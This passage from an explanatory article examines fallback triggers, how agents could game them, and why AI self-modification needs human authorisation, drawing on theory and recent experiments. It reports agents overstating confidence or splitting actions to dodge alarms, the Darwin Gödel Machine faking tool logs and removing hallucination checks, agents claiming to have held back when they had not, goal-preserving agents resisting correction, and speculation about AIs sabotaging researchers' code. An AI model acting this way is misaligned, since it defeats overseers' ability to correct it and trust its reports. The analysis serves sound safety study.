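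The results probably overstate how well the program works. Its designers wrote the scenarios around the same three gaps that it checks for. There were also only 24 authorised tasks, so each one counts for about four percentage points. Newer models may also have less need for the program when the rules are clear. Pochampally gave three 2026 models written policies that settled each case, and they decided correctly at least 97% of the time. But somebody has to write a policy that covers the case, and a prompt can't stop an agent that ignores it.

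### Combining independent checks

Two imperfect checks can be much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful actions. Together they miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same actions. Two copies of one language model are likely to share many errors, and asking one model the same question twice is just another way to measure its confidence. A query that looks for recent orders is a better check on the database agent, because it uses different data and a different method. If the two checks disagree, that is a good reason to stop and find out which is wrong.

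Engineers must also decide how to combine the two checks. If either one can stop the agent, fewer harmful actions get through, but false alarms nearly double. If the agent stops only when both flag an action, false alarms become rare, but a harmful action gets through whenever either check misses it.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. A trigger catches 90% of the harmful actions and also fires on 5% of the rest. It then produces

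- 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 true alarms
- 0.05 × 995 ≈ 50 false alarms

Only about one fallback in twelve is warranted, even though the trigger is right about 95% of the time. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that a small error rate among them outweighs nearly perfect detection. In general, if a share h of actions is harmful, and the trigger catches a share s of those and fires on a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are warranted is

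hs/(hs + (1 − h)f)

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 50 | 1 in 12 |
| Catches 99% of harmful actions | 4.95 | 50 | 1 in 11 |
| Fires on 1% of harmless actions | 4.5 | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 50 actions in 1,000 are harmful | 45 | 47.5 | 1 in 2 |
| Either of two such independent triggers can fire | 4.95 | 97 | 1 in 21 |

Better detection barely changes the ratio of true alarms to false ones, while a lower false-alarm rate improves it a great deal. Engineers can also improve the ratio by applying a trigger only where harm is more common, such as to deletions instead of every command.

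Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many hazardous cases. Five in six of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's scenarios required a pause. With their program, GPT-4o failed to complete 2 of the 24 authorised tasks. If both failures were false alarms, and the same rates held where only 5 actions in 1,000 were harmful, about one alarm in nineteen would be warranted. The proportion might be higher in ordinary use, since most everyday actions are less sensitive than those in the test.

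Falling back can be worthwhile even when only one alarm in twelve is warranted. Suppose each fallback takes three minutes of a manager's time and she always recognises a harmful action. Reviewing the 54 alarms takes her about 163 minutes and prevents 4.5 harmful actions, or 36 minutes per action. That is worthwhile if a mistaken deletion takes a day to repair, but not if staff can undo it in a minute. The estimate also assumes that she reads the fiftieth false alarm as carefully as the first, which people often don't.

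Graded modes, like those for the database move, can reduce this drawback. A weak alarm might only make the agent archive accounts instead of deleting them, while permanent deletion would always need the manager's approval.

### Can a system learn to game its trigger?

A trigger that works in testing may stop working once training rewards the system for how it uses the trigger. Suppose developers give an agent 1 point for completing a task and nothing for asking or failing. Guessing never scores worse than asking, so training will favour an agent that guesses, or one that reports high confidence to avoid a fallback. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that many agent benchmarks score this way. They cite an analysis of web agents in which the graders gave zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

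Developers can reward honest confidence with a scoring rule. If a system reports confidence c, it loses (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. If it is really right with probability p, its average loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. A system that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average by reporting 70%, and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

But the reward for completing the task can easily outweigh this incentive if the reported confidence also determines whether the system may continue. Suppose the system must fall back whenever it reports confidence below 90%, and completing the task correctly earns 1 point. By reporting 90%, the same system loses an extra 0.04 points under the scoring rule but gains an expected 0.7 points from the task, so it does much better by overstating its confidence.

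Rewarding fallbacks creates the opposite problem. Suppose asking for help earns 0.4, a completed task earns 1, and developers deduct 0.6 for the time a long task takes. An agent with a 90% chance of success would average 0.3 by attempting the task, so it earns more by claiming to be unsure and asking for help. Staff would then receive many difficult tasks that the agent could have done.

The published evidence is consistent with the worry that models understate their doubt, but it falls well short of showing that they hide it deliberately. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a model called Tülu 3 abstained less after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They suspect that such rewards favour definite answers, but they did not test this. In 2.6% of the runs where Liu and colleagues' agents should have stopped, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held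 back. The false claim could as easily be a confused summary as a learned deception, but a fallback trigger that relied on the agent's account would fail in either case.

In principle, developers can remove both incentives by making rewards reflect the actual benefit or harm of each outcome. An agent that gains 1 for a right action, loses 99 for a wrong one and loses 1 for a fallback does best by acting only when it is more than 98% confident that the action is right. This requires a good estimate of the harm and a grader that recognises harmful actions. Liu and colleagues' paired tasks can help because the two versions of each task require opposite responses, so an agent gains nothing by always acting or always asking.

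Triggers that don't depend on an agent's confidence are harder to game, since an agent cannot raise a spending limit by claiming to be certain. But if training rewards completed tasks, an agent may learn what sets off a trigger and avoid it by splitting a payment or labelling a deletion as an archive operation. Keeping alarms out of the reward removes only some of this pressure, because every fallback delays the task.

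Staff can look for gaming by checking a random sample of actions that raised no alarm. In the example of 5 harmful actions in 1,000, about one in 1,900 unflagged actions is harmful when the trigger is working, so a sample of 500 would probably contain none. If the agent learned to avoid the trigger and the share of harmful actions caught fell from 90% to 20%, the same sample would contain about two. An audit of this size could reveal that the trigger has largely stopped working, but a small decline would be very hard to notice. Staff can test for a small decline more efficiently by planting requests that they know the agent should refuse or question, as long as the agent can't tell them apart from real work.

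## Why should changing itself need more permission than other actions?

If an agent has learned to avoid a trigger, the trigger is still there for staff to test. But an agent that can edit its own scaffold can delete the trigger. The authorisation rule is meant to prevent this by requiring approval for scaffold edits, even ones that staff could undo in a minute.

This rule needs a justification, because many ordinary actions do more harm than many self-modifications. Emailing ten thousand customers by mistake is worse than saving a badly worded note. The four main arguments for the rule concern how long a mistake lasts, what happens to the checks, whether earlier tests still apply, and how one change affects the next.

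### A mistake that repeats

If the database agent deletes the wrong account, it makes one mistake, but if it changes its rule for recognising old accounts, it may repeat a mistake every time it uses the rule. If an edit raises its error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the agent will make about 2,000 errors over the next million decisions instead of 1,000. The extra errors may not look unusual, since the agent was already making some.

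Staff would probably miss the difference in a short test. In a trial of 1,000 decisions, they would expect one error from the old version and two from the new one. But by chance, the old version would make two or more errors in about a quarter of trials, and the new version would make one or none in about four out of ten. Staff would need to check around 10,000 decisions before they could usually tell the versions apart.

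Improvements repeat as well, however. If an edit affects N decisions, the gain from a good edit and the loss from a bad one both grow N times, so persistence alone doesn't make the gamble any worse. It does make asking more worthwhile, because one answer now covers N decisions. With a reviewer who is right with probability q and an asking cost of k, the agent should act on its own guess only if

p > q − k/(N(G + L))

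Suppose G + L = 2, k = 1 and q = 0.99. For a single decision, the threshold is 0.49, so an agent that is 95% sure should act without asking the reviewer. For an edit that affects 1,000 decisions, the threshold is 0.9895, so the same agent should ask.

This argument supports asking permission for any lasting change, not only self-modification. A script that the agent writes for the billing department will also repeat its errors every night. The agent's own instructions differ mainly in that they can affect every task it performs. Staff can also limit the damage by regularly comparing versions and restoring the old one if the new one does worse. If they would catch the fault within a week, N is the number of decisions made in that week rather than a million.

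### A change that removes its own check

In the earlier trigger example, 5 in every 1,000 actions were harmful and the trigger caught 90% of them, so one harmful action got through in every 2,000 actions. If an edit disables the trigger, one gets through in every 200. The alarms also stop, so a manager who judged the agent by the number of alarms would think it had improved.

The agent need not intend any of this. It might remove a slow query because it delays most tasks, without recognising that it also catches "old" accounts with recent orders. An ordinary mistake usually leaves the checks in place for next time, but this mistake removes one of them.

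The argument applies only to changes that can affect a check. If the database itself limits deletions, and the agent can't alter the database's permissions, the agent can't remove the limit by rewriting its own prompt. Engineers could therefore protect the checks and let the agent change everything else.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, doubted that such barriers would hold against a very capable system. In a talk recorded in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined designers giving a system a revulsion to editing its own source code. The system might build another agent to run the modified computations, or add a layer of interpreted code and edit that instead. His examples assume more than the case of an agent that deletes a slow query, because his system is actively looking for a way around the barrier. But they show why the authorisation rule has to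 cover successors and the scaffold as well as the system's original code.

### Tests of an earlier version

Suppose a company spends a month testing its agent, and the agent then rewrites its own instructions. The test results now describe a system that is no longer running. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that most safety methods have this limitation because they certify a snapshot of a system's behaviour. How far the old results still apply depends on the change. Changing a date format probably leaves nearly all of them valid, while a new training run could affect any of them.

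Running the tests again should be enough for many changes, but Wang and colleagues point out that tests of present behaviour can miss a loss of "teachability", a system's capacity to take in later corrections. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and that edits its update rule so that corrections count for less and less. It keeps improving at its tasks and looks competent, but the same amount of correction now changes it very little.

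Suppose, for illustration, that each correction closes 20% of the remaining gap between what the agent does and what staff want. Ten corrections then close 89% of the original gap. If the agent edits itself so that each correction closes only 2%, ten corrections close 18%. A test run before any corrections would give both versions the same score.

Wang and colleagues report a small synthetic study in which visible competence stayed nearly the same while corrections had much less effect. They do not claim to have found this in deployed systems. Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to learn during ordinary training, but a self-modifying agent poses an extra danger because it can select the changes that cause the loss, since ignoring corrections may improve its score. Developers can test for this by giving each new version a batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour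 changes. Systems that never modify themselves may need the same test.

### Each change judged by the last version

Suppose an agent considers 50 changes to itself, with a 1% chance each time that it accepts a harmful one. If its judgement stays the same, it will accept 0.5 harmful changes on average. If each change also raises the error rate by a twentieth, the rate reaches about 11% by the fiftieth change, and the expected total is about 2.1. If each change instead lowers the rate by a twentieth, the expected total is about 0.18.

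The changes an agent makes to itself can compound, for better or worse. An agent whose judgement is getting worse will use that same judgement to decide whether it is improving. A test that the agent cannot edit, or a person who compares each version with the original, can stop errors from building on one another. That person can also be wrong and may struggle to understand a complicated change, but the agent's last edit did not alter their judgement. Researchers have measured losses of safety in some agents that changed themselves.

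### Would an agent protect its own goal?

These arguments would matter less if we could rely on a capable agent to reject harmful changes to itself. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants to win at chess will expect to win fewer games if it stops wanting to, so it has a reason to keep that goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges the future by its current one and modifies itself only for a strict gain.

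Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They imagine a chess program that gets a reward for winning, and that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score, 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

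- A hedonistic agent scores each future situation by the goal it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but assumes that its present way of choosing moves will continue whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present goal and takes account of how the change would alter its later moves.

Suppose the program now earns an average of 0.6 per game, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring whether it won. It values a game k steps ahead at γᵏ times its score, with γ = 0.9, so a steady score of s per game is worth s/(1 − γ) = 10s in total. The three agents compare the options as follows, counting from the first game after the edit.

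| Agent | Keep the goal | Make the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent can always get the maximum value by making such an edit to its goal. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its full score. The ignorant agent has no reason to make the edit or to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. The theorem for the realistic agent holds however the agent breaks ties, so it is stronger than earlier results, which showed only that some optimal agent would refrain from the edit.

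A realistic agent may still make changes that preserve its goal, such as speeding up its code. The model assumes that the agent knows what every change would do, which weakens the case for trusting it with its own source code. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program to get rewards for games it hasn't won.

A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. If its designers specified the wrong utility function, Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist their attempts to replace it. An agent meant to keep learning what people want may edit itself to stop learning, because it judges a later change of goal by its present goal and counts the change as a loss. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected reward. The agent's caution about self-modification can't replace human authorisation,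 because it protects the goal from the people who would correct it as well as from the agent's own mistakes.

### Changing only after a proof

Another way to do without human approval is to require a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one component that handles its ordinary tasks and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment.

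The searcher tries out pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof. It carries out a rewrite when it finds a proof that making the change now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite would not be worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. The machine may replace the proof searcher too, as long as the old searcher proves that this is useful.

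The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements about a sufficiently rich system have no proof within it, and limits on time and memory rule out many more. Schmidhuber sees little reason to worry, because people can't do much either if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful. But people can accept a change on good evidence without a proof, as engineers do with nearly all software. They can also question the utility function, which the machine takes as given.

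Another difficulty is that the machine has to trust the reasoning of its next version. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, much as a tile repeats across a floor.

Suppose the database agent deletes an account only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that staff could restore it. The agent is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule. It can't check the successor's decisions one by one, because it doesn't yet know what they will be, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves from T is true. If the agent also reasons from T, it has to prove that its own axioms are trustworthy.

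Löb's theorem prevents this. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. An agent that could establish this kind of trust in T's proofs for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that staff can restore an account with no backup.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so. Combining the two, it proves P.
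2. T can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". It therefore proves "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S.
4. T has now proved S, so by step 1 it proves P.

An agent can avoid the contradiction by approving only successors that reason from weaker axioms than its own. But each generation would then trust less powerful reasoning than the one before. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, defeats much of the purpose of self-improvement.

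Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem raised by Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops logics of knowledge and belief in which not all of the theorem's conditions hold. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting a second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

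Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once to maximise expected utility never strictly prefers a plan that modifies itself. The proof assumes that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it is built. For a more realistic agent that chooses one action at a time, their first proof also assumes that the agent's individual choices fit together well. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and sketch a version with different assumptions. Even a successful proof of this kind would not rule out self-modification, because an agent with no strict preference for changing itself might still do so when the options are tied.

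Probabilistic reasoning may remove the logical obstacle, but an agent in a company would still need a reliable model of the customers, staff and software its changes affect. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes AI's recent success to a shift from logic to statistical learning. Modern agents that rewrite their code usually rely on tests instead of proofs.

### When the models outgrow the data

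A change can improve an agent's results on limited test data while making its conclusions less reliable. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove an immediate gain by its own measure. Unlike a Gödel machine, the agent doesn't weigh all the later consequences.

Their example is a learner that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes, and that may increase the polynomial's degree d. Points where the polynomial is positive go into one class and the rest go into the other. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, but that is enough to match every possible labelling of d + 1 points. The VC dimension of a family of models, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way, which here is d + 1.

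Suppose the database agent has 20 accounts that staff have labelled "abandoned" or "in use", each idle for a different length of time. At degree 1, the agent can make only one cut, so if that cut gets 19 accounts right, it has probably found a real pattern. At degree 19, it can match all 20 labels even if they are random. Raising the degree never makes the best possible fit worse, so an agent that judges itself by its fit to these 20 accounts may keep raising the degree long after it has stopped learning anything about other accounts.

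Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning reliably if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could reach, taken together. Learning reliably means that, with enough examples from any source, the agent will probably find a model nearly as good as the best available. Limiting each model separately isn't enough, because the capacity of the combined family may still have no limit.

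One proposal sets two conditions for each change. The new version must do better by a set margin on separate data, and its capacity must stay below a limit that depends on the number of training examples. Under the proposal's assumptions, an agent that applies both conditions keeps the guarantee, and each change it accepts truly reduces its error.

The guarantee applies when every example comes independently from the same unchanging source, which is rarely true of a company's data. An agent that loses the guarantee won't necessarily fail. Large neural networks can memorise their training data and still do well on new cases, because real data are much easier to learn from than the worst case the theorem has to cover. The result supports limits on self-modification, but it doesn't show that a human must approve changes, since a separate program could enforce both gates.

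But it does add to the worry about correction. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent whose capacity is large compared with the number of corrections it receives may treat each correction as a special case. If the agent is told that it should not have archived the Alvarez account, it might leave that account alone and keep archiving others like it.

### Where does learning become self-modification?

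All learning changes the learner, and people can't approve every change separately, so the choice of which changes need permission may look arbitrary.

Theoretical definitions of self-modification don't always make the distinction a company needs. Everitt and colleagues don't count Q-learning as self-modification, even though its preferred actions change with experience, because it follows one fixed rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. By the same reasoning, a note that deletions need no review, stored in the database agent's memory, could count as mere experience, while a rewrite that makes the agent's code faster without changing any decision could count as self-modification.

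The four arguments suggest a more practical distinction, based on whether a change could disable a check, invalidate many tests or affect how the agent judges later changes. A saved date format is unlikely to do any of these things, even though it lasts, while the note about deletions could do all of them. The boundary will still be partly a matter of judgement, and two companies could reasonably put it in different places. The same is true of spending limits, and it isn't a reason to go without either.

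Some self-modifications repair faults, and delaying them does harm. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and finds a repair that should reduce its error rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. The repair has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of raising the rate to 0.3%, which nobody would notice for 30 days. A good repair prevents 10 errors a day, so each day spent waiting for approval allows 9 avoidable errors on average. A bad repair would add 300 errors before anyone noticed, so a reviewer who would recognise it prevents 30 on average. Approval is therefore worth waiting for if it takes one day. If it takes two weeks, waiting allows 126 errors and still prevents only 30, so the agent would do better to make the repair at once.

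People can reduce this conflict by reviewing urgent repairs quickly or approving some kinds of repair in advance. The agent can also fall back to a safe default while it waits. For example, if it finds a fault in the code that merges accounts, it can stop merging them, which protects customers without running new code.

### Would capable systems refuse to improve themselves?

Capable systems might also avoid improving themselves even without the authorisation rule. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply to an AI deciding whether to create or become one. The improved system might have different goals and be better at achieving them, so the original would have a reason to hold back.

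An AI that copies its training reward into a new system may not pass on its actual goal. Salib imagines an AI that developers rewarded for making paper clips, but that learned to value bending metal. It uses the same reward to train a better system, which discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The new system makes more clips, but from the original's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent. To pass on its goal, the original would have to find it among billions of weights, which human researchers couldn't do either.

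Trained systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and others in which an agent was rewarded for opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were always more chests than keys in training, so the agent learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

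Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs had any say. If several such systems existed, they might coordinate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code.

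The argument applies best to changes that could alter a system's goals, such as retraining. It gives an agent much less reason to avoid adding a tool or saving a note, because neither changes its weights, and Salib treats faster hardware as a relatively low-risk improvement. The argument also depends on the system understanding its own goals and acting to protect them. An agent without that understanding might change itself simply because its developers set it up to do so.

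Even where the argument holds, the AI is protecting its own goals, which may not be the ones people want it to have. Once it could align its successors with itself, it would no longer have this reason to wait. Salib also suggests that AIs might try to stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. Such an AI might make few unauthorised changes to itself, but it could obstruct changes that people had authorised.

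## What has happened when AI systems changed themselves?

The systems that have changed themselves so far are much simpler than the ones Salib imagines. Most did so because researchers gave them the tools and told them to. In one experiment, however, an agent told only to fix an application retrained and replaced its own model.

### Agents that rewrote their own tools

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes SICA, an early agent that used basic programming tools to edit its own scaffold while its underlying language model stayed the same. Its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, rose from 17% to 53%.

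tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) explains some of the changes. SICA looked through a record of what its earlier versions had got wrong and wrote fixes. At first it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, so it gave itself a tool that changes only the necessary lines. By the ninth round it had added a tool for finding its way around large programs. An experienced engineer would have made the first of these changes straight away. Much of the gain therefore probably reflects how basic the first scaffold was, and an agent that already has good tools may gain much less.

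The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) works on a larger scale. It writes variants of its own code, tests them on programming tasks and keeps the successful ones in an archive, from which it builds more. A change only has to raise the score to be kept. tianpan.co reports that the DGM faked logs of tool use and removed markers meant to detect hallucinations (results that a model has made up). Removing the markers is a real example of an edit that disables its own check, but one research system can't show how common such edits are.

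People wrote the DGM's procedure for proposing changes, and the agent could not alter it. *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, an article in The Decoder, describes a 2026 system without this restriction, developed by Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does a task and another part modifies the whole program, including itself.

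| Task | Score at the start | Score after self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference will accept a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

On programming, the hyperagent only matched the original DGM. The other two results are more interesting because the DGM scored close to zero outside programming unless people adapted it by hand. An agent gets better at editing its own code when it gets better at programming, but not when it gets better at judging papers.

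The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain in paper review. Random guessing would be right about half the time on a decision to accept or reject, so a zero suggests that the first version failed to give usable answers. A fairer baseline is an existing system that did not modify itself, which scored 0.630.

Hyperagents come close to the stricter definitions of recursive self-improvement, because they revise the part that produces the improvements. But the researchers kept the DGM's archive and its testing and selection, so a variant still had to do well on tasks to be useful. The scores measure only how well the agents did those tasks, so a loss of safety wouldn't show up in them.

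Researchers also usually design and test each method of self-improvement in a single setting, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026), which covers agents that handle images, screens or robots as well as text. Some methods may not work in other settings. For example, a model can train on the majority vote among its own answers to a maths problem, but a robot has no comparable way to tell whether two sequences of movements amount to the same answer.

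### A model that edited its own weights

Developers normally train a model by using an optimisation algorithm to adjust its weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that a language model could instead read another model's weights and edit them the way a programmer edits code. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also quotes Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, as saying that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

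Two weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reported a model doing this to itself. They used four sizes of an open model, Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. A session went as follows:

1. The model answered 256 practice maths problems and received the graded answers.
2. It wrote code to examine its weights and change them. The software blocked any form of training.
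3. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its edited and original versions on the same problems.
4. It submitted its edit or withdrew it.

The largest model's main weakness was often failing to finish its answers. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Its best edit raised a single setting by 0.5 in 48 of its layers. According to the model, this made those layers forget earlier text faster, which helped it avoid getting stuck. Accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, while the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The edit seems to have helped mostly by letting the model finish, and there is little sign that the model learned new mathematics.

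That edit came from a series of eight sessions with an extra safeguard. Before the model made its final decision, separate software compared its edit with the original on 256 problems that the model could not see. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Session | Decision | Change in the check | Change on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | +2.5 | +0.5, which may be chance |
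| 2 | Submitted | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Withdrew, having found no edit worth keeping | No check | Not tested |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew after the check | +0.2 in each | Not tested |
| 8 | Submitted | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The edits from sessions 1 and 8 did equally well in the check, but one turned out to be nearly worthless and the other the best of all. The check had a standard error of about 1.2 points and allowed only a quarter as much text per answer as the final test. A check like this can easily catch a disastrous edit but is a poor way to choose between small improvements.

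Fan and colleagues write that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, because each submitted edit scored higher than the one it replaced. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so they could just as easily have come in another order. Three edits scoring 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8% can come in six orders, only one of which runs from lowest to highest. In the reverse order, the model in use would have got worse twice, because the check compared each edit with the original model rather than the version it would replace.

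The smaller models did much worse. The 2B model described itself as having no editable weights, and about nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed. The 4B model tested its edits 17 times, and each time the edited version solved none of the problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end of the session.

The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. It had mostly added random noise to its last few layers, and had tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, which could not reveal a loss. It concluded that its changes had "made things worse or had no effect", but submitted them anyway. Testing on 20 ordinary problems would have exposed the damage, because a model with 47.5% accuracy has only about a 3 in a million chance of getting all 20 wrong. The session had no outside check,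 so only the model's own judgement could have stopped the edit.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to rewrite themselves emerges with scale. Their evidence is thin, since each of the smaller models had just one complete session on its own weights, and all four models belong to one family. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November, and their paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

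A second experiment tested whether a model could repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of each model with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. They then asked the undamaged model to fix the copy, without saying where the fault was. Only the 27B model succeeded. It found the damaged matrix from one weight that was 1,397 times the typical size, then limited the extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

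The repair also changed 19 undamaged matrices. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy reached 55%. The 27B model had diagnosed the fault correctly but lost much of the benefit through unnecessary edits. Its own tests did not reveal this because they compared the whole repair with the damaged copy, which solved nothing, so almost any repair would have looked good.

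Fan and colleagues ask that every model produced by this kind of self-improvement be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and that a person confirm it before use. They measured accuracy on maths and image problems, so their results don't show whether an edit that makes 48 layers forget faster also affects how the model follows instructions or refuses harmful requests. The sessions behind the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor, so a person could make such edits without a large company's computers.

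### Improvement without understanding

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a different set-up with a much smaller version of Qwen3.5, which has 0.8 billion weights. The model receives a list of 318 groups of its weights, chooses one or two, reads some statistics about them and proposes a change, such as multiplying a block of weights by 2. A separate program tests each valid change on two batches of practice questions. It keeps the change if the model gets more answers right overall and does no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposes the next change, so both gains and mistakes can build up.

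In the best of many runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on a test of school maths and from 7.0% to 32.2% on a harder one. Some of the successful edits changed only 16 numbers. In runs that Ling and colleagues picked in advance, the average gains were smaller, at 24.7 and 7.7 percentage points.

The model showed little understanding of what it was doing. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole group of weights, which the instructions forbade. The program kept 12% of the valid ones, or under 4% of all proposals. When the list followed the order of the model's layers, 62% of valid edits were to the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was in random order.

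The model's explanations were no better. The explanation for the edit behind one of the model's best scores described undoing a multiplication by about −1.98, but the edit multiplied the weights by that number again. Another read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from an answer to a maths question.

Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. On the school maths test, the best randomly edited model scored 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for the best self-edited model under the same selection rules. On the harder test, the same number of random attempts produced no improvement, while the self-edited model reached 17.3%. The model's choices therefore added something, but much of the improvement came from testing and selection. Results were similar on average when the unedited model proposed all the changes, so there is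 no clear sign that the model became a better editor as it improved at maths.

Edits that passed the test often made the model worse. In the version with the smallest batches, the model's accuracy on separate questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds in which the program kept an edit. A useless edit could easily pass by chance. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of getting each question right, answers afresh every time, and is tested on two batches of 32 questions before and after an edit that does nothing. It will do at least as well on both batches, and better on at least one, about 31% of the time. A program that tries a dozen such edits in a round is very likely to keep one. Larger batches reduced the problem, but on the harder test, a third of the rounds that kept an edit made the model worse.

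A model with 0.8 billion weights improved itself, while models up to eleven times larger, in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, did nothing or broke themselves. The most likely reason is that a separate program rejected the smaller model's bad edits, while the larger models had to reject their own. The two experiments also allowed different kinds of edit and used different problems, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that an outside check can matter more than the skill of the system proposing the changes.

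### When safety falls as skill rises

A gate that measures only task performance can let through changes that make a system less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls this "misevolution", where an agent's self-improvement deviates from what people intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

One of their tests used four models that had trained on data they generated themselves. Three benchmarks measured how often each model responded safely to harmful requests, and a fourth, RedCode, measured how often the two coding models refused. The table gives the percentages before and after self-training.

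| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
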